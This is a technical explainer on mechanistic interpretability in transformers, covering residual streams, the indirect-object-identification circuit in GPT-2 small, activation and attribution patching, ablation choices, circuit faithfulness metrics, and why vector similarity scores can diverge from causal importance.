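# Similarity, causal importance and faithful circuits in transformers

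## Components, circuits and causal importance

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the layers produce those scores. Much of their work starts by asking which parts of a model produced a particular answer.

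The direct way to find out whether part of a transformer matters is to disable it, run the model again and measure how far the answer shifts. But even a small model has tens of thousands of connections to test, so a score computed from a single ordinary run is appealing. Examples are the attention that one part pays to a word, or the distance between a part's output and some other vector. Whether such a score can replace the experiment depends on what the parts of a transformer are and what it means for one of them to matter.

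### The residual stream and the parts that write to it

A transformer holds a vector at every token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. In GPT-2 the vector begins as an embedding, a learned representation of the token and its position. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back, so if x enters an attention layer and the layer outputs y, then x + y leaves it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as this running total, the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer's output stays there until a later layer's output cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits, the raw scores that a softmax function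 turns into probabilities.

Two kinds of part write to the stream. An attention block moves information between token positions, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head does the following:

1. It multiplies the stream at every position j by a matrix V, which gives a value vector vⱼ = Vxⱼ.
2. For the position i that it is updating, it mixes the value vectors in proportion to its attention weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1 over the positions up to and including i. They come from a softmax over dot products between a "query" vector computed at i and a "key" vector computed at each j.
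3. It multiplies the mixture by an output projection O and adds Orᵢ to the stream at position i.

A head's attention weights determine which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices (V and O) determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues show why each head can be treated as a separate component. Engineers usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and summing.

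The other kind of part is the MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It reads the stream at that position, passes it through a layer of neurons with a non-linear response, and adds the result back. MLP blocks have been harder to analyze than heads. Elhage and colleagues based their account on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they call the lack of MLP blocks a major weakness.

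The model applies layer normalisation before each component reads the residual stream and again before the unembedding. This rescales the vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the components' contributions add exactly in the stream but only approximately in the logits.

### From a sum to a graph

The input to a component is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can treat each term as a separate connection. This turns the model into a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output.

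The graph is already large for GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this work. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the logits, for 158 nodes, and counts a head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. A head in the third layer has 27 nodes before it (the token input, 24 heads and two MLP blocks), so it has 81 incoming edges. Across the model, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the same total.

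Researchers choose how detailed to make the graph. They can split nodes into single neurons, merge them into whole layers, or treat the same head at two token positions as two nodes.

### A running example: which name comes next?

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) made it the standard test case by tracing how GPT-2 small performs it. One simple way to complete every sentence of this form is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

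Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This logit difference is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability, and a difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56, a ratio of about 35 to 1, and it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name is only 49%, since many other words could follow "gave a drink to". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a stricter criterion in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and find that the right name is the model's single most probable output in 92% of their sentences.

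The logit difference suits experiments on components because even a small contribution shifts it slightly, whereas accuracy changes only when the two names swap rank. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous metrics for this reason when the aim is to give components partial credit. The choice of metric can also affect the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in which the last token of the subject looked considerably more important under probability than under logit difference.

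An experiment also needs a counterfactual input to compare the sentence with, one that matches the original except in the detail that decides the answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name now occurs twice, so Mary and John become roughly equally likely and the logit difference falls to around zero. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" instead makes John the right answer.

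These choices affect what an experiment can find. The next word in the Sally sentence should still be a name, so a component that only makes the model more likely to predict names will behave much the same on both inputs, and swapping its activation between them will have little effect. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

### Causal importance

The causal importance of a component is the change in a chosen output measure m when someone removes the component or replaces its activation, the vector it writes. In symbols, for a component c,

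importance(c) = m(full model) − m(full model with c replaced).

The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the activation that c has on the counterfactual input, which is called activation patching. With the logit difference as m, a positive value means that c was pushing the model towards "Mary", and a negative value means that c was pushing it away. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 caused large rises, because those two heads had been pushing the model away from the right answer.

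A component's importance depends on the task, the measure, what replaces the component's output, and what the rest of the model is doing. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that contributed most to the logit difference together, it fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They also found that the effects of removing single MLP blocks did not add up to the effect of removing many. The model still did well when they removed any one block except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all eleven later blocks at once.

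### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 heads. Counted only at the token positions where they act, these heads make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. In outline, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Heads at the end of the sentence use that signal to steer another group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it into the output.

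Testing such a proposal means running the circuit alone, with everything else ablated. Hanna and colleagues spell out how to do this edge by edge. Let zᵤ be the output of node u in the current run and z′ᵤ its output on the counterfactual input, and let iₑ equal 1 if edge e belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Each node v then receives

Σ [iₑzᵤ + (1 − iₑ)z′ᵤ],

summed over the edges e that run from an earlier node u to v. Inside the circuit, signals flow as usual, while every other edge carries what it would have carried for Sally. With all edges in the circuit this is an ordinary run on the original sentence, and with none it is equivalent to a run on the counterfactual.

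Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m(C) is the output measure with only circuit C intact, m(full) is its value for the whole model, and m(empty) its value with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and a circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

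Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and a proposed circuit 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the gap. Suppose a second circuit leaves out the heads that write against the right answer and reaches 3.8. Its faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.0 = 1.1. It outperforms the full model, which also makes it a less exact account of the model. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants the parts that support the answer or the full mechanism, and Mueller and colleagues complain that studies often mix these two aims.

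Published faithfulness figures do not all use this formula. The best-known figure is the 87% that Wang and colleagues report for their 26 heads. Their circuit's logit difference falls 0.46, or 13%, short of the full model's 3.56, and they do not correct for what an empty circuit would achieve. They also ablate with average activations rather than single counterfactual ones. Khadka compares whole probability distributions over the next token, without singling out the two names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method change the scores considerably. A faithfulness of 0.87 may therefore measure different things in different studies.

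AI researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer. In the circuit sense, the term applies only to subgraphs, so a model that writes no reasoning can still have a perfectly faithful circuit.

### How similarity differs from both

Similarity is a relation between vectors or patterns, such as the angle between two outputs. Causal importance is a property of a component, and faithfulness is a property of a subgraph. A toy case from Wang and colleagues shows that the three measures can give very different results. A model has two identical chains of components, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. Matching components in the two chains output the same vectors, so any measure of similarity between them reaches its maximum. Disabling one component in A doesn't change the answer, because B still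 produces it, so that component's causal importance, tested alone, is zero. But A still gives the right answer when everything else is ablated, so it has a faithfulness of 1 even though none of its components is important when tested alone.

Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfect duplicates, but they think some redundancy is likely on a narrow task. The heads that took over from the name movers are a partial example of this redundancy.

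The reason to use similarity despite these gaps is that it takes less computation. Exact activation patching takes at least one run of the model per edge, which for GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs of sentences means more than 32 million runs before batching. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that needed over a week, so they could patch edge by edge only in the two smallest of their four models. Gradient-based approximations, known as attribution patching, need only a handful of runs, but they still estimate the effect of an intervention and require a counterfactual input and an output measure.

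Similarity scores require no intervention, and they come in four kinds. The first is attention weights, which are the most readily available because the model already computes them. The second measures how close a component's output is to the sum it joins. *Information Flow Routes* (2024), for example, keeps a connection in the graph if the vector it carries is close to that sum. The third compares a layer's input with its output, on the assumption that a layer that barely changes the residual stream contributes little. The fourth compares whole sets of representations, or the features a model has learned, to see whether two layers or two models arrange the same inputs in the same way.

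## How interventions score components, and where they mislead

To test how well a similarity score predicts causal importance, researchers usually compare it with causal importance measured by activation patching. Activation patching has many versions, and the choice of version affects which components look important.

### Replacing one activation

To measure how much head 9.9 matters for the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher can do the following:

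1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the counterfactual sentence, in which Sally gives the drink, and save the output of head 9.9.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one. All later components then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the first one.

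If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.7, the head's importance is 0.8. The first two runs can be reused for every component, so only the third has to be repeated. The two sentences should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

This procedure removes information from a working run, which tests whether an activation is necessary while everything else is in place. A researcher can also restore information to a run that lacks it, by starting from the Sally sentence, inserting the head's output from the original sentence and measuring how much of the logit difference returns. This tests whether the activation is sufficient, given whatever the two sentences have in common.

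Removing a component and restoring it can give conflicting results. In the toy model with two identical chains, A and B, removing a component of A doesn't change the answer, but restoring that component in a counterfactual run brings the answer back. The reverse happens when an answer depends on two components together. Removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

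Circuits raise the same issue. Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient by keeping it and ablating the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a test of necessity called completeness, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. If the circuit is necessary, the model should then do no better than with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Chain A would pass the faithfulness test but fail the completeness test, because B still works without it.

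Miller and colleagues point out another difference between removing and restoring. If researchers ablate everything outside the circuit on the original sentence, information about the original names can reach the output only through the circuit. If they instead restore the circuit's activations in a counterfactual run, that information can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Both tests are called faithfulness, but the second is less strict.

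### What to put in place of the activation

Besides the counterfactual activation, researchers substitute zeros (zero ablation), the component's average activation over a set of inputs (mean ablation) or its activation on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). (Some papers also use "resample" for counterfactual patching.) Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fifth option, optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant vector that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's. They find this vector by gradient descent.

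Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's activation can harm a model's performance in two ways. It deletes information that later components need, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The new activation may resemble the one for some other input, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. Any constant replacement deletes all the component's information about the particular input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

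They tested this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ablating each attention head and MLP block and measuring how far the predictions moved from the full model's. For each method, the table shows how closely its ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, and how much damage optimal ablation does compared with that method for the median component.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage |
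|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over task inputs | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation on a random task input | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual input | 1 | 88.9% |

By this argument, about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from the zeros themselves rather than the lost information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

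Counterfactual ablation causes much less of this collateral damage because the two sentences share most of their tokens. However, someone has to construct a suitable pair of inputs for every task, which is hard for broad behaviours. The replacement also depends on the original sentence, so it can carry over useful information, such as the fact that a name comes next. Mean ablation likewise preserves any information that is constant across the inputs.

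The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, and the heads responsible for the extra one. It reports that replacing those heads' outputs with zeros, means or values tailored to each example had the same effect, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. The choice matters more where the effects are subtler. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single-head ablation to rank the heads in GPT-2 small, looking for backup heads, which compensate when others fail. The ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

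A good score is not enough to recommend a method. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), circuits scored well much more easily under activation patching than under mean ablation, but the researchers found the activation patching circuits less satisfying as explanations and validated their circuits with mean ablation instead.

### Estimating every replacement at once

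Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component or edge by estimating all the effects together from gradients. Let a be a component's activation on the original sentence and a′ its activation on the counterfactual. The estimated change in the output measure m is

(a′ − a) · ∇ₐm,

the change in activation times the gradient of the output measure at a. The gradient gives the rate at which m changes when each number in a moves slightly, and the method assumes that this rate holds all the way from a to a′. One backward pass computes the gradients for every component. Reversing the sign of the estimate gives importance as defined earlier.

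Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. For an edge from node u to node v, Hanna and colleagues write the score as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the two sentences and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of a loss L with respect to v's input. They set L = −m, so a positive score marks an edge that supports the right answer. Since the backward pass has already computed the gradient at every node's input, scoring another edge takes only one more dot product.

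Attribution patching fails when the gradient at the original activation doesn't reflect the effect of the full change. Suppose m equals an activation between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for larger activations. If the activation is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

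(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(blend k), for k = 1 to K.

Each blend mixes the token embeddings of the two sentences, moving from the counterfactual towards the original. Hanna and colleagues use five blends (K = 5). If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this average by the activation's total change of 2 gives an estimated importance of 0.8, compared with a true value of 1.

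A second variant blends activations inside the model instead of the embeddings, and its cost also grows with the number of layers. For one pair of sentences in GPT-2 small, the methods need roughly this much computation:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | one forward pass for each of 32,491 edges |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | five forward and five backward passes, plus the runs that supply the activations |
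| EAP-IG, blending activations | about 60 of each (five steps for each of 12 layers) |

Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had correlations above 0.8 with exact patching, while EAP's were lower in every task. But compared with EAP, EAP-IG didn't have a consistently smaller total error, and its ranking of all the edges matched exact patching less closely. It did better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a circuit.

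Missing a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which the circuit needs, while the other methods did.

### From ranked scores to circuits

Any method that scores edges can produce a circuit, most simply by keeping the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute values retains edges that push against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than the simple cutoff. They then delete any node with no incoming or no outgoing edge in the circuit, since such a node can't pass on information from the original sentence.

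The result depends on n, and a method that does well at 100 edges may do badly at 1,000. Mueller and colleagues therefore test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k. They summarise the curve in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk. Zero is best.

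If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size, its CPR would be 0.8 and its CMD 0.2. If their faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, the CPR would be 1.2 but the CMD would still be 0.2. CPR therefore rewards circuits that outperform the model, while CMD penalises deviation from the model's performance in either direction.

Both measures give a lot of weight to large circuits. Half of the range of k lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, while the circuits with 1–2% of the edges that Hanna and colleagues aim for cover a hundredth of it. If faithfulness stayed at zero up to half of the edges and then rose steadily to 1, the CMD would be 0.75. Mueller and colleagues report the same CMD for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small. On that task and model, EAP with counterfactual activations scores 0.03. Attribution patching on whole nodes scores 0.36, partly because including a node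 counts as including all its outgoing edges. Exact patching doesn't always score best on these measures, even though the other methods approximate it.

### How the test changes the faithfulness score

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tested other researchers' published circuits in different ways. They identified six choices in designing such a test: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what to replace the ablated activations with; which token positions to intervene on; whether to remove or restore activations; and whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven studies they reviewed had made the same choices.

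Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit after ablating whole heads with averages, position by position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. Ablating edges at specific token positions best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median score well over 100%. Using activations from individual counterfactual sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some versions of the test gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

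A circuit's score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences before computing a percentage. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher figures. The per-sentence percentages varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50 points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from sentences on which the full model's logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero. Because the percentages vary so much, a circuit with a good average can still be a poor account of many individual sentences.

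A tiny transformer, compiled from a known program instead of trained, shows why no single score is correct. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries information that the program uses only for token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but the edge can be left out under counterfactual ablation, which keeps the information intact. An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and concluded that three automatic methods, all based on counterfactual ablation, failed to recover it fully. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges rather than nodes, all three perfectly recovered the counterfactual-ablation circuit.

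Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name, while mean ablation suits those who take that expectation for granted.

Later work compares methods more consistently, but the scores still depend on the kind of ablation used. Mueller and colleagues fix the counterfactual for every input and evaluate every method with the same kind of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with mean ablation to check the results it obtained with zero ablation. Scores in newer models are also sensitive to this choice. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates its circuits first with counterfactual activations and then with averages. With averages, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to an accuracy of 0.00 on a task of completing a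 Python function's documentation, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated, which would make the smallest circuits the most sensitive.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

The faithfulness scores above came from ablating the intended parts, but Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an implementation error that removes something else. In each block of GPT-2 small, a single output projection acts on the joined results of the 12 heads. Each head has its own slice of the vector before the projection, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

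A programmer who wants to disable one head may zero a head-sized slice of the block's output, because the output is easy to reach in code. But this removes part of every head's contribution and leaves the rest of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct method zeroes the slice before the projection. Huang found the faulty version in existing code that nobody had audited.

She compared the two versions on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small is given four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions correlated at r = 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

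Huang also examined the output measure. GPT-2 small answered none of her 200 addition problems correctly, so ablating a head could not lower its accuracy, even if the head mattered for arithmetic. On the copying task, the model scored 99.5%, and removing a head could considerably reduce its confidence without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems because it can change even when accuracy does not.

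Her third check compared the heads with the largest effects to other heads. She chose the top five using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

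This shows that the heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for everything else. Four of the five are in the first two layers. After Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying, the chosen heads' advantage over random ones was only suggestive (p = 0.078). It was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274), although the same comparison favoured the chosen heads in DistilGPT2. She used only zero ablation, so part of the measured effect could be spoofing. Both models also belong to the same small family, but the error could occur in any transformer that applies a shared projection after its heads.

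Replacing only part of an activation is another way to ablate the wrong quantity. Some methods train a direction in the residual stream and copy only that direction from one run to another. This often has a larger effect than copying the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of the separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part moves the output three times as far as the whole vector does, the rest must move it two-thirds of the way back.

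Intervening on a trained direction had about three times the effect of copying the whole vector in Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review task, and 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect across six small models. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole vector removed most of the excess, so the excess came largely from the training objective. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a part matters. Copying the whole vector involves no training, so its effect is a useful reference for judging the trained direction's effect.

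### When attribution patching diverges from exact patching

Researchers working with large models often use attribution patching in place of the experiment, so its errors can end up in the yardstick too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse where they come from. Writing δ for a′ − a, the true change in the output measure is

δ · ∇ₐm + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the second, H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, or how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang find that this curvature comes mainly from the components downstream of the patched one. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Some earlier fixes were incomplete because they dealt only with the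 patched component.

The ratio of the second term to the first indicates whether to trust an estimate. If it is far below 1, the estimate is usually sound, and if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the second term for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the estimates with a high ratio. A version that takes several smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

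How much this matters varies greatly between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping a word for a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", or deleting the instruction. They then restored activations from the original instruction at individual layers and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

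Attribution patching and exact patching correlated at r = 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but at only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the worst cases in π0.5, attribution patching estimated positive effects where exact patching found negative ones. Removing these cases raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't account for the whole failure. The rank correlation rose more, from 0.097 to 0.251, so the estimates may still contain a little information about which layers matter more. The two models differ in how the instruction reaches the part that plans movements, among other things, and the experiment doesn't show which difference is responsible.

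The same experiment includes a case where a large causal effect accompanied similar representations. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction produced some of the largest attribution patching effects but hardly changed the layers' representations, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Approximation error is unlikely to explain this, because attribution patching closely tracks exact patching in this model.

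Exact measurements of a few components can correct many of the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a handful of components cause most of the error, with four accounting for 80% of it in one GPT-2 example. Many components' errors on a given prompt also have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small sample exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

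Corrections work better over many prompts, because a component's error tends to recur. On a fact-completion task, measuring a component's error on some prompts and using it to correct the component's average effect on others cut the error by 75% to 79%. These figures apply to components patched one at a time. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate individual scores don't guarantee a faithful circuit, in which many ablations act together.

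### Using interventions to test similarity scores

The faults above can make a good similarity score look bad. A score that perfectly matched the correct ablation results in Huang's experiment would correlate at only 0.057 with the faulty code's results. The choice of replacement has a similar but milder effect. In Li and Janson's data, a score that ranked components exactly as counterfactual ablation does would have a rank correlation of 0.59 with zero ablation. Before concluding that a similarity score fails, researchers should check that their code removes what they intended and compare the score with at least two kinds of ablation. The agreement between the ablations shows how much agreement researchers can reasonably expect from the score.

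Benchmarks can also put similarity scores at a disadvantage by testing circuits with information the scores didn't have. Mueller and colleagues evaluate all circuits with counterfactual activations, while many similarity scores use only the original input. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD is 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.28 with averages, although the method is otherwise the same. The gap is much smaller in Llama-3.1 8B (0.01 against 0.04). When a similarity score does worse than EAP with counterfactual activations, some of the difference may therefore reflect the missing counterfactual, so EAP with averages is a fairer baseline.

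A poor score can also look good when the important heads are concentrated in a few layers, as in Huang's copying task, because a score that merely favours those layers will appear to find them. Comparing the selected heads with others from the same layers reveals this problem. The equivalent check for a circuit is to compare it with random sets of edges of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This test is easy to pass, however, since many of the random edges won't form a path from input to output.

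When exact patching of every component is too slow, researchers can apply it to a sample. The sample should include components that the similarity score ranks low as well as those it ranks high. Checking only the high-scoring components can show that some of them don't matter, but it won't find important components that the score missed.

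## What a similarity score leaves out

A similarity score can conflict with an ablation result even when the ablation removes the right numbers, because the score omits two of the quantities that determine causal importance. A first-order approximation shows which quantities are missing.

Let z be the vector that a component adds to the residual stream on the original input, z′ the vector that replaces it, and y the resulting sum. Attribution patching estimates the component's importance, to first order, as (z − z′) · g, where g is the gradient of the output measure m with respect to z. The gradient with respect to y is the same, because changing z changes y by the same amount.

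A similarity score compares z with y. It omits the alternative output z′ and g, which reflects what later components read from the stream and how that affects m. The score also stays the same when a researcher switches to another output measure, because z and y don't change, even though g and the components' importance can.

### When similarity and importance agree

Suppose the replacement is zero and the gradient points along the sum, so that z′ = 0 and g = cy for some positive number c. A component's importance is then

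(z − 0) · cy = c(z · y).

The dot product z · y is a similarity score that, under these conditions, ranks components exactly by first-order importance. Since all the vectors add up to y, dividing each dot product by y · y gives shares that add up to 1.

Closeness can also be measured as the squared length of y minus the squared distance from z to y, which equals 2(z · y) − z · z. This is roughly twice the dot product when z is much shorter than y and not nearly at right angles to it. The L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, suits a gradient with the same size in every coordinate and the same signs as y. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can rank a tiny vector above a large one that has a larger effect.

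The agreement no longer holds if g and y point in different directions. A component whose output is at right angles to g has no first-order importance, even if that output is close to y. If g points in the opposite direction to y, the components whose outputs have the largest dot products with y lower m the most.

It also breaks down if z′ is far from zero. If z′ equals z, patching changes nothing, and if z′ equals −z, patching has twice the first-order effect of zeroing.

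### A large vector that no component reads

Suppose component A writes (10, 0) to a two-coordinate residual stream and component B writes (0, 0.5), so the sum is (10, 0.5). A later component, the reader, outputs 4 times the second coordinate, which is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

*Information Flow Routes* measures a vector's closeness to the sum as the L1 length of the sum minus the L1 distance between the two. The sum has length 10.5. A is 0.5 away from it, so its closeness is 10, while B is 10 away and has a closeness of 0.5. Dividing each closeness by their total gives A about 95% of the importance and B about 5%.

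Removing A leaves (0, 0.5), and the reader still computes 2. Removing B leaves (10, 0), and the reading falls to 0. The gradient of the reading is (0, 4), so the first-order formula gives A an importance of 0 and B an importance of 2. Both values are exact because this reader is linear.

B's importance still depends on which output replaces its own, although its closeness score is 5% in every case. If B also writes (0, 0.5) on the counterfactual input, patching it has no effect, and if it writes (0, −0.5) there, its importance is 4.

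In a transformer, components normalise the stream before they read it. Suppose the reader first divides the stream by its length, which is √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 10.01. The reading becomes 2 / 10.01 ≈ 0.20. Without A, the length is only 0.5 and the reading rises to 2 / 0.5 = 4. A has a large effect on the reading, although the reader ignores the coordinate that A writes to, because A's large vector increases the length by which B's signal is divided.

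| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector written | (10, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Share of importance by L1 closeness | 95% | 5% |
| Drop in the reading when removed, no normalisation | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in the reading when removed, with normalisation | −3.80 | 0.20 |

With normalisation, A has the larger effect, as the closeness score suggests, but with the opposite sign. The first-order estimate, −0.20 for A and 0.20 for B, is also poor here because removing A changes the scale far too much for a straight-line approximation.

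The two estimates cancel because scaling up the whole stream leaves a normalised reading unchanged, so the gradient of that reading is always at right angles to y. For a single normalised reader, the condition g = cy can therefore hold only if the gradient is zero. It can hold approximately when g is the gradient of the model's final output at an earlier layer, because later components add vectors that don't grow with the stream.

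### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) supplies part of what a comparison with y leaves out. It compares a component's output with a direction that the model is known to use for its answer. Let d be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", and S the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The component's score is

(z · d) / S.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this version for two tokens, where a positive score means the component promotes one token over the other. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies the method to single tokens, ignoring layer normalisation, and splits each head's contribution by the position it came from. This shows how much two different parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

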